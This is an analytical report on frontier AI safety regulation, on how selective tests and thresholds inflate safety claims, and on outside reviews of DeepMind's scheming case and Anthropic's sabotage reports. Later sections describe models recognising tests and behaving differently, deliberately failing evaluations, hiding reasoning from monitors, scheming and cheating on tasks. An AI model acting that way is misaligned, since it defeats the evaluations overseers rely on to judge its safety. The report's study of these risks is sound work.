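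A signatory first writes a safety and security framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each systemic risk, the framework must explain and justify how the company will decide whether the risk is acceptable, usually by defining tiers of capability. METR (2025) has published a template based mainly on the Code, with example wording and sections for companies to fill in. A company that uses it still has to set the boundaries between tiers itself.

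The signatory then writes a model report for the AI Office, normally before it puts the model on the European market. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This comes close to a safety case, because the developer must go beyond listing test results to argue for a conclusion and identify in advance some ways the argument could fail.

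Suppose a developer argues that its safeguards will stop people from using a model to make a biological weapon. It might state that this justification would fail if someone published a reliable way around the safeguards. If that happened, the developer would have to reassess the risk and update the report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to updating its report when it has reasonable grounds to think its justification has been "materially undermined". The company also promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

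The Code also requires evaluations by qualified, independent outsiders, with two exceptions. A developer does not need them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It also does not need them if it searches early and openly for suitable evaluators and finds none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the developer is the first to decide whether they apply.

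A developer that has not signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the developer compare its measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. The developer can release its model while the Commission is still deciding whether the developer's method is adequate, whereas an airline must wait for approval before using an alternative method.

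Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

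The Commission is therefore the closest thing frontier AI has to the British offshore regulator, but AI developers do not need its acceptance before releasing a model. By the time the AI Office finds a flaw in a model report, millions of people may already be using the model. Recalling the model would not undo some harms. For example, someone who had stolen its weights would still have them.

### Executive Order 14409

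The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 addresses models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. National security agencies build classified tests of this ability and set a threshold, and the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they first release them to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

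Under the order, the government chooses the test and judges the result, whereas the state laws leave both to the developer. But participation is voluntary, so the order is not regulation in the National Academies' sense. Developers who take part provide a model rather than an argument that the model is safe. Secret tests may be harder to prepare for than the public one that Volkswagen's software recognised, but the public cannot assess them.

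The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes involving federally funded research centres in the assessment. The objection is a weaker version of the usual one to self-grading, because the National Security Agency does not earn revenue from a model's release.

| Regime | Main type | Sets acceptable risk | Chooses the evidence | Reads or judges it | Can stop a release |
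|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Management-based | Developer | Developer | The public and the emergency office read parts of it | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Management-based | Developer | Developer | The public and a state office read parts of it | Nobody, on safety grounds |
| Illinois law | Management-based, with an audit | Developer | Developer | An auditor checks compliance | Nobody, on safety grounds |
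| EU Act and Code | Management-based, with a duty to justify the risk | Developer, subject to challenge | Mostly the developer | AI Office | The Commission, usually after release |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary testing | Government sets a capability threshold, not a risk level | Government | National Security Agency | Nobody |

### A second document for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI could have submitted their existing safety policies as the frameworks that SB 53 requires. Each wrote a separate document instead.

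Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It sets out capability tiers and the company's approach to safeguards against cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic now also lists harmful manipulation among the risks it covers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

Gallagher, whose organisation, the Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, argues that this arrangement lets Anthropic keep its detailed commitments in a policy the law cannot enforce. She describes the compliance framework as "significantly thinner" than the scaling policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk tiers. If she is right, an auditor could confirm every year that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework without learning whether it had kept the stricter commitments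 in its scaling policy.

Anthropic said its voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. The company supported SB 53, saying it would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Anthropic openly dropped its promise about adequate safeguards less than two months after the law took effect, but that promise was in the voluntary policy.

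Putting the promise in the legal document would not have made it permanent. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But breaking the promise while it was still in the document could have led to a fine.

OpenAI says its document, published in May 2026, is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It serves as OpenAI's full framework under SB 53 but only as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code, so European regulators should see more than the public does.

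It covers more than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework in one respect, because its thresholds for harm are far lower and roughly match those in SB 53. It also covers harmful manipulation, though it sets no tiers for that risk and calls its approach "exploratory".

It commits OpenAI to less than the voluntary framework does when a model becomes very dangerous. Its top tier for cyberattacks closely resembles the voluntary framework's Critical level, but it does not require OpenAI to halt development at that tier. It rules out deployment if the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels", but does not quantify those levels or specify safeguards for each tier. It says OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts, whereas the Code requires independent evaluations.

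OpenAI says it has two documents because it wants the voluntary framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to change as the company's practices do. The voluntary framework also defines risk differently and applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model, so it can cover models that the law leaves out. OpenAI still describes it as "the foundation" of its approach.

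These reasons are plausible, but both companies also have a legal incentive to keep their most specific promises out of the compliance document. Under SB 53, testing late, as Anthropic did in 2024, could be a violation if the compliance framework set a deadline, but not if it promised only to test "regularly", so a cautious lawyer would remove the deadline. If legislators made every voluntary policy binding, companies might make those policies as vague as the compliance documents. A legislature that wants specific commitments may therefore have to write some of them itself.

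Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 is better for leaving out such requirements, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to find the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical details, but she does not think companies should either. In finance, she points out, a separate body supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards that companies have to follow.

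SB 53 does apply to the voluntary policies in one way, because its ban on false or misleading statements covers anything a developer says, anywhere, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company announced that a model had passed an internal review that never happened, the Attorney General could sue, even if only the voluntary policy had promised the review. If the company cancelled the review and said so, it would probably not have broken the law.

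## How can the choice of tests and metrics make a weak case look strong?

A company can make only true statements about a model and still leave readers more confident in its safety than the evidence justifies. One way this happens is metric selection, which means choosing the tests, thresholds or readings of a rule that favour the company's conclusion. Confirmation bias can lead a company to do this without bad faith.

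### Where the choices arise

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

The developer has to set a threshold, the score at which it would treat the model as dangerous. A model that solves 45 per cent of a set of hacking problems would count as dangerous with a threshold of 40 per cent, but not with one of 50. If the developer already knows roughly how the model will score, it can decide the outcome by choosing the threshold.

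The developer also has to choose the test and its conditions. Short hacking puzzles are cheap and easy to mark, but a model that is bad at them might still do well in a simulated company network. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards, it was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests, but with safeguards the two performed about equally. A developer who argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability should rely on the tests without safeguards, because an attacker might get around the safeguards.

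Testers then decide how hard to work at bringing out what the model can do, a process researchers call elicitation. They can give it better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts. A model that solves a problem on 10 per cent of attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Attackers can often try again, so the higher figure may be closer to the real danger. But a developer who hopes for a low score has little reason to spend weeks raising it.

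After testing, the developer decides which results to publish and what to compare them with. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares the new model's honesty with that of Grok 4, which did worse. It also reports that prompt injection, in which hidden instructions try to hijack a model, succeeded 33 per cent of the time, but it gives no earlier figure. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) had reported 5 per cent or less on a test of the same name. The settings may have changed, so the model may not have become that much easier to hijack. But the newer card concludes that safety training greatly improved robustness, and someone who read only that card would not know about the lower earlier figure.

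Finally, someone has to decide whether the results trigger a rule in the company's framework. If the rule is ambiguous and the company settles its meaning after seeing the results, it can pick the reading that allows the release. If there are three plausible readings, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of letting a dangerous model through, the chance that at least one would is 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³).

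### How much a passed test is worth

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds.

In an invented example, a safe model passes a test with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3. A reader starts with even odds that the model is safe. The company commits to one test in advance, runs it and reports a pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the reader should be 75 per cent sure that the model is safe.

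Now suppose the company runs five independent tests of this kind and reports only one that the model passed. It can do this whenever the model passes at least once, which happens almost always with a safe model (1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999) and 83 per cent of the time with a dangerous one (1 − 0.7⁵). A reported pass is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one, and the reader should be about 55 per cent sure that the model is safe. A reader who does not know about the other four tests will still be 75 per cent sure.

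If the company shows all five results and only one is a pass, they are strong evidence that the model is dangerous. The chance of exactly one pass is 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00045 for a safe model and 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.36 for a dangerous one.

| What the company does | Likelihood ratio for safety | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes one test in advance and reports a pass | 3 | 75% |
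| Runs five tests and reports only one pass | About 1.2 | About 55% |
| Runs five tests and shows one pass and four failures | About 1/800 | About 0.1% |

The pass loses most of its value because the company looked at the five results before choosing which to report. If the company had picked one at random and it happened to be a pass, the ratio would still be 3, even with the other four left out.

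Real tests are seldom independent. Suppose four of the five are near copies that always give the same result, so the company has in effect run two tests. If the model passes only one of the five, it must have passed the fifth test and failed the four copies. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a safe model and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for a dangerous one, so the evidence favours danger by only about 2.3 to 1 instead of 800 to 1. Picking out one pass to report also misleads less, because the company has had fewer real chances to get one. The ratio in favour of safety rises from 1.2 to about 1.9.

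Correlation between tests also weakens the evidence from passing them. If each pass favours safety by 3 to 1, five passes on independent tests favour it by 243 to 1 (3⁵). If four of the five tests are near copies of each other, the same passes favour it by only about 9 to 1. A long list of passed tests may therefore be little stronger evidence than a short one, and a reader needs to know how much the tests overlap as well as how many there were.

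### Twenty-seven private entries

The best evidence of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images.

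To find out how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other companies scored between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The identical copies scored differently purely by chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which suggests a typical error of about 10. If a company entered 27 identical copies, the best would score about 20 points too high on average, assuming the errors were independent and normally distributed. Versions that really differ would give the company a wider range of scores to choose from.

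Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on data from the leaderboard. When they raised the share of that data in one model's training from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model gained little on other tasks.

The researchers disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their experiment with identical copies is still convincing, because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the rival companies. They accept that companies have good reasons to test privately, and propose that the site limit the number of private entries and publish every score.

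A company with several candidate versions of a model might reasonably release the one that does best on its safety tests. That version probably is safer than the others, but its winning score is partly luck. The company should test it again on new questions and report the second score.

### Safety tests that measure ability

A company can also mislead by choosing a test that any capable model would pass. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with a single measure of general ability, calculated from ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with ability and with the amount of computing used in training.

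For example, a well-known truthfulness test consists of questions about popular misconceptions. A model that knows more will answer more of them correctly, even if it is just as willing to deceive people. If a capable model would pass whether it is safe or dangerous, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a pass is almost no evidence that it is safe. The researchers call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". Scores on some benchmarks, including some tests of bias, were much less closely correlated with general ability.

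Several of the same researchers released a benchmark called MASK in 2025 that tries to separate honesty from knowledge. Testers pressure a model to lie, ask it about the same subject in a neutral setting, and compare the answers. A false answer does not count as a lie if the model believes it. Larger models may be more accurate on MASK without being more honest, so a company cannot rely on general progress to improve its honesty score.

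General ability is less of a problem in tests of dangerous knowledge, because a more capable model should score higher on them. But these tests may overlap so much that running several adds little to running one. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes a related mistake, in which companies test a narrow task and then claim a broad ability such as "reasoning". Safety claims can be too broad in the same way. A model that fails multiple-choice questions about viruses might still be able to help someone in a laboratory.

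### Results without explanations

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about their models' dangerous abilities. He mainly criticized the companies for seldom explaining why their results indicated that the models were safe or what result would have changed their minds.

OpenAI concluded that its model o3 could not yet meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. Of the four tests it reported, the model did well on one and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but they can't be found in the published scores. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model with people. Anthropic had warned, when discussing an earlier model, that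 one biology test was so easy that it could no longer rule out danger. It reported the same test for the Claude 4 models without repeating the warning.

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies often did too little to bring out their models' full abilities. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for a model that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, though Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable. Meta had reported weak results on some cybersecurity tests, but other researchers who repeated them with better methods raised one score from 5 to 100 per cent. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman admitted that he had picked out cases of bad testing because companies publish too little for a systematic study, so his examples show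 how large such errors can be but not how common they are.

Some of this has improved since 2025. The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credited Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research, and OpenAI with a broad set of tests and varied outside testing. The panel still found that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds.

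Labs also still often report scores without explaining them. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports 65.5 per cent on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, on which human experts average about 22 per cent. The card calls this a "safety-threshold evaluation" but does not give the threshold. The card for Grok 4.20 wrongly states that the model did worse than people on a test about gene cloning, although its own table shows the model at 67 per cent and people at 60. The same sentence appeared in the card for Grok 4.1, where it was true, so xAI most likely copied it carelessly.

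### xAI and the 50 per cent limit

A numerical threshold should make it harder to choose metrics that make a weak case look strong, because anyone can compare the threshold with the result. In a framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) allowed a model to be deployed only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. This limit was clear but undemanding, and its link to catastrophe was doubtful. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on Stein-Perlman's blog, argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment".

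Six days later xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reports that the coding model was dishonest 71.9 per cent of the time but does not mention the limit. xAI argued that the result did not raise serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also considered the overall risk low because the model was less capable than Grok 4 of helping with weapons or hacking.

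These arguments might justify a different rule for coding models, but the rule xAI had just published made no exception for them. In the card, xAI also acknowledges that people could use the model for general chat, and gives this as its reason for running the usual tests at all. Gallagher adds that a coding model may pose a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot, because it can take actions.

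Later models did better, but xAI also changed how it measured and used the result.

| Model | Card published | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
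| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

Customers could use Grok 4 Fast with or without a reasoning step, so whether the model met the limit depended on which mode xAI counted. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports rates for both modes. An instruction to be truthful lowered the rates to 21 per cent with reasoning and 54 per cent without, and the second rate was still over the limit.

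Grok 4.1 narrowly passed in both modes. MASK has 1,000 questions, so if they are a sample of the situations in which a model might lie, a measured rate of 49 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points. The true rate could easily have been above half. On a separate test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, Grok 4.1 scored 19 and 23 per cent in its two modes, up from 7 per cent for Grok 4. xAI had set no limit for sycophancy, so this result could not count against the release.

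In December xAI (2025) repeated the 50 per cent limit in a framework written to comply with SB 53. After the law took effect in January, another release like Grok Code Fast 1 could have led to a fine. On 30 June xAI (2026) adopted a new framework without the limit. Release decisions now reflect "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In the card for Grok 4.5, xAI describes the honesty score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

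The newest scores are so low partly because xAI changed the grading. MASK-Rectified does not count a statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This may well be an improvement, since an actor playing a part is not lying, but it makes the fall from 27 per cent to less than 1 per cent very hard to interpret. xAI could have graded its older models in the same way, but the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 compare those two models only with each other. xAI also corrected the honesty results for Grok 4.6 five days after publishing the card, according to its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

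The Future of Life Institute's panel, which considered evidence up to early June 2026, found that no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its release decisions, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 supports this finding, because the model exceeded the company's own limit by more than 20 points.

### OpenAI and an ambiguous condition

Companies feel the most pressure to conclude that a model is below a threshold when crossing it would delay a product. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, who quotes him, notes that Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

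On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as having High capability in cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had assigned that level in that area. The dispute was about which safeguards the High threshold required.

According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts contrary to people's intentions. In the card's introduction, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI,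 concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can find security flaws but loses track of a long task is less likely to cause serious trouble on its own. But OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Its reading therefore made the safeguards depend on a condition it could not reliably test, and it resolved the uncertainty in favour of fewer safeguards. Six months later it did the opposite with Astra, applying stricter controls because it could not rule out Critical abilities.

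OpenAI's interpretation would have been much more persuasive if the company had published it before it had a model to release. Nobody outside OpenAI could settle the dispute before the release. The question soon affected more users, because OpenAI's next general-purpose reasoning model also received safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card.

### Google and the older evaluations

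A company can also avoid a new test by classifying a product as a version of something it has already tested. Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning problems, on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

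Gallagher's organisation asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that people had used it for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model.

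The timing gives her point some support. But a model can also score much higher on puzzles if it has more time to think, so the jump alone does not show that Google had changed the underlying model.

Google's first answer would be incomplete even if it was true, because extra thinking time is a form of elicitation. If Deep Think gets much more out of Gemini 3 Pro than ordinary use does, tests of ordinary use may underestimate how much Deep Think can help an attacker. Reusing the earlier evaluations was reasonable if they gave the model as much time and as many tools as the new product does.

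The further evaluations could have settled the matter, but readers can judge little from a statement that the results were reassuring. Google did not say in its reply which tests it had run or what result would have stopped the launch.

### When the model recognises the test

Evidence can mislead through ordinary mistakes, even if nobody has selected it. In the card for Grok 4.1, xAI disclosed that its earlier cards had reported refusals of harmful requests for English prompts only, although the test covered six languages. Anthropic relied on a flawed staff survey in one of its reports. Such mistakes can make a model look better or worse than it is, although a company may be slower to find one that makes its model look better.

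A model that recognises a test is a harder problem. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. A test scenario may be recognisable because it is too neat or resembles published tests in the model's training data. Both of xAI's 2025 frameworks warn that a model that can tell it is being tested may change its behaviour "intentionally or unintentionally".

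For Grok 4.20, xAI used an automated tool to build detailed scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. The model said that it might be in a test in 9 per cent of the audits, compared with 10 per cent for Grok 4 and 8 per cent for Grok 4.1. xAI called this "low but non-negligible" and noted that a model might recognise a test without saying so. The share of audits in which the model recognised the test could therefore be much higher than 9 per cent. But a model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently.

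The invented example shows how much damage this could do. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the company's set of tests. If it does, it behaves well and passes each test with probability 0.9, the same as a safe model. Otherwise it passes each with probability 0.3, as before. The company runs five tests, the model passes all of them, and the company reports everything.

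A safe model passes all five tests with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The dangerous model does so with probability 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.30. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2, but it would have been 243 if the dangerous model could not recognise the tests. Passing more tests of the same kind would leave the ratio at about 2, because a dangerous model that recognises the tests passes them as often as a safe one.

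A model could also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous ability. Its low score would then look like evidence that it could not help an attacker.

Developers can make tests more realistic, as xAI tried to do for Grok 4.20, but a capable model may still detect small differences from real use. They can also look inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers identified internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed some of them, the model misbehaved more often. Outside reviewers can repeat this kind of check only if the developer gives them access to the model's internal workings.

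## What have outsiders found when they read developers' safety cases?

Outsiders have published only a few detailed reviews of frontier developers' safety arguments. The reviewers, none of whom had the power to stop a release, found weak steps in every argument they read. In one case they concluded that the developer was probably right but had not shown it.

### Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

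In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). This is an inability argument, so the company did not have to prove that the model had no such goals, which would be much harder.

The argument rests on two claims. The first is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as who is watching it and how). The second, based on test results, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

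The second branch is easier to defend because it claims only that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. A reader who is 70 per cent sure that the model lacks stealth, and independently 70 per cent sure that it lacks situational awareness, should be 91 per cent sure that it lacks at least one (1 − 0.3²). But if the reader is only 60 per cent sure of the first branch, that severe harm requires both abilities, the whole argument holds with a probability of about 55 per cent (0.91 × 0.6). The two sets of tests may also fail together, since a model that deliberately did badly on one would probably do badly on the other.

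*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months, with six people each working roughly a day a week for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

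The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create. Under this method, a safety case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. The reviewers therefore went through the argument step by step and listed possible doubts, which the method calls defeaters. They checked whether each conclusion followed from its premises, whether the evidence supported the premises, and whether the general theories behind the argument were true. They also wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deploying the system.

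The team followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was unsafe. To avoid groupthink, each member first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team also worked out for itself how a model used inside Google might cause harm, for example by weakening the company's safety systems in ways that a later model could exploit.

### What the case left undefined

Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it had said that society should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that, until society agrees, the developer has to say what its claim covers. For their review, they counted a single incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

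The case also lacked a model of the system, a description of exactly what the company was calling safe and where people would use it. The reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered Gemini alone or Gemini with software tools and long-term memory, which might make it more capable. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Chrome. A scheming model could do far more damage if it were deployed across all of Google.

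It was also unclear how long the case would remain valid. It relied on the model lacking situational awareness, which developers, including Google DeepMind, were trying to increase because it makes models more useful. Barrett and colleagues wanted the case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it, much as the EU Code requires of model reports.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

In the first branch of its argument, Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary workplace oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. The company labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison, with no worked examples or formal threat modelling.

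They then looked for counterexamples and found two. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital started using faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks were enough to cause the damage without any stealth.

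Knight Capital is the weaker example, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both events were accidents, while the safety case is about deliberate harm. But a scheming model could submit a harmful change that looked like an honest mistake, and it would only have to get past the checks once.

Google DeepMind could answer that it meant something much worse. Elsewhere it had described severe harms as ones that "significantly harm humanity", and a day of crashed computers might not qualify. The CrowdStrike example disproves the premise only by the reviewers' standard, so whether one of the argument's main premises is true depends on the missing definition of severe harm.

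### What Google DeepMind's tests supported

Barrett and colleagues weighed the test results by the logic of likelihood ratios but gave their answers in words, because they thought any numbers would be too subjective and the tests overlapped.

Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks the company had designed. They found weak support for the claim that matters for deployment decisions, that the model lacks such stealth in real use. Their conclusions about situational awareness were similar. A model may fail a test but succeed in real use because it has better tools or more background information there, or because it failed the test deliberately. The safety case did not rule out deliberate failure.

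The reviewers also argued that behavioural tests cannot give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision without an understanding of how the model works inside. If they are right, most of the evidence developers now publish would be inadequate for a model that might be very dangerous. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power check how a company designs and manages its products as well as testing them, and the reviewers wanted similar evidence about Google DeepMind. They also doubted that people could oversee AI systems as they oversee employees, because AI may produce more work than anyone can read and many copies may make the same mistake at once.

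Barrett and colleagues concluded that Google DeepMind's safety case had important gaps as support for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether the company had used it that way. If the company wrote it purely as research, the gaps are less serious, but readers then do not know why it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

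The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and Google DeepMind might have been able to fill many of the gaps from its own files. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, as the British offshore regulator does.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had much closer contact with the developer it was reviewing, Anthropic, which shared unpublished material and answered METR's questions for each of the three reviews below. The March and May reviews cover the same model, Claude Opus 4.6.

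| Published | Anthropic's conclusion | Time from start to publication | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | About ten weeks | Agreed, and found the evidence strong enough overall |
| March 2026 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | About four weeks | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
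| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | About nine weeks | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

Sabotage here is when a model uses its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of these arguments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for future obligations. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

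For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several were about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Monitors can read this text for signs of bad intentions. But if a company penalises a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

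Anthropic first said that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This was probably an honest mistake, since Anthropic corrected it itself, but nobody outside the company could have found it by reading the public report.

METR's early draft review of Anthropic's report raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published review has 3 significant and 9 minor ones, mostly because Anthropic changed its report or answered the objections. Someone who read only the published review would underestimate how much METR had found. The largest remaining disagreement was over whether Opus 4 could act on bad goals almost instinctively, without writing out any reasoning. METR thought this was possible in principle but unlikely to be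 dangerous in such a limited model.

METR also had to take much of what Anthropic said on trust. It planned confidential interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had completed only one by publication. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power training had used.

### A more capable model

Opus 4.6 was more capable, so Anthropic could rely less on the limits of its abilities. In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. The model might recognise the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how that would affect the model's behaviour. METR also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It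 had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had run and checked the two models differently.

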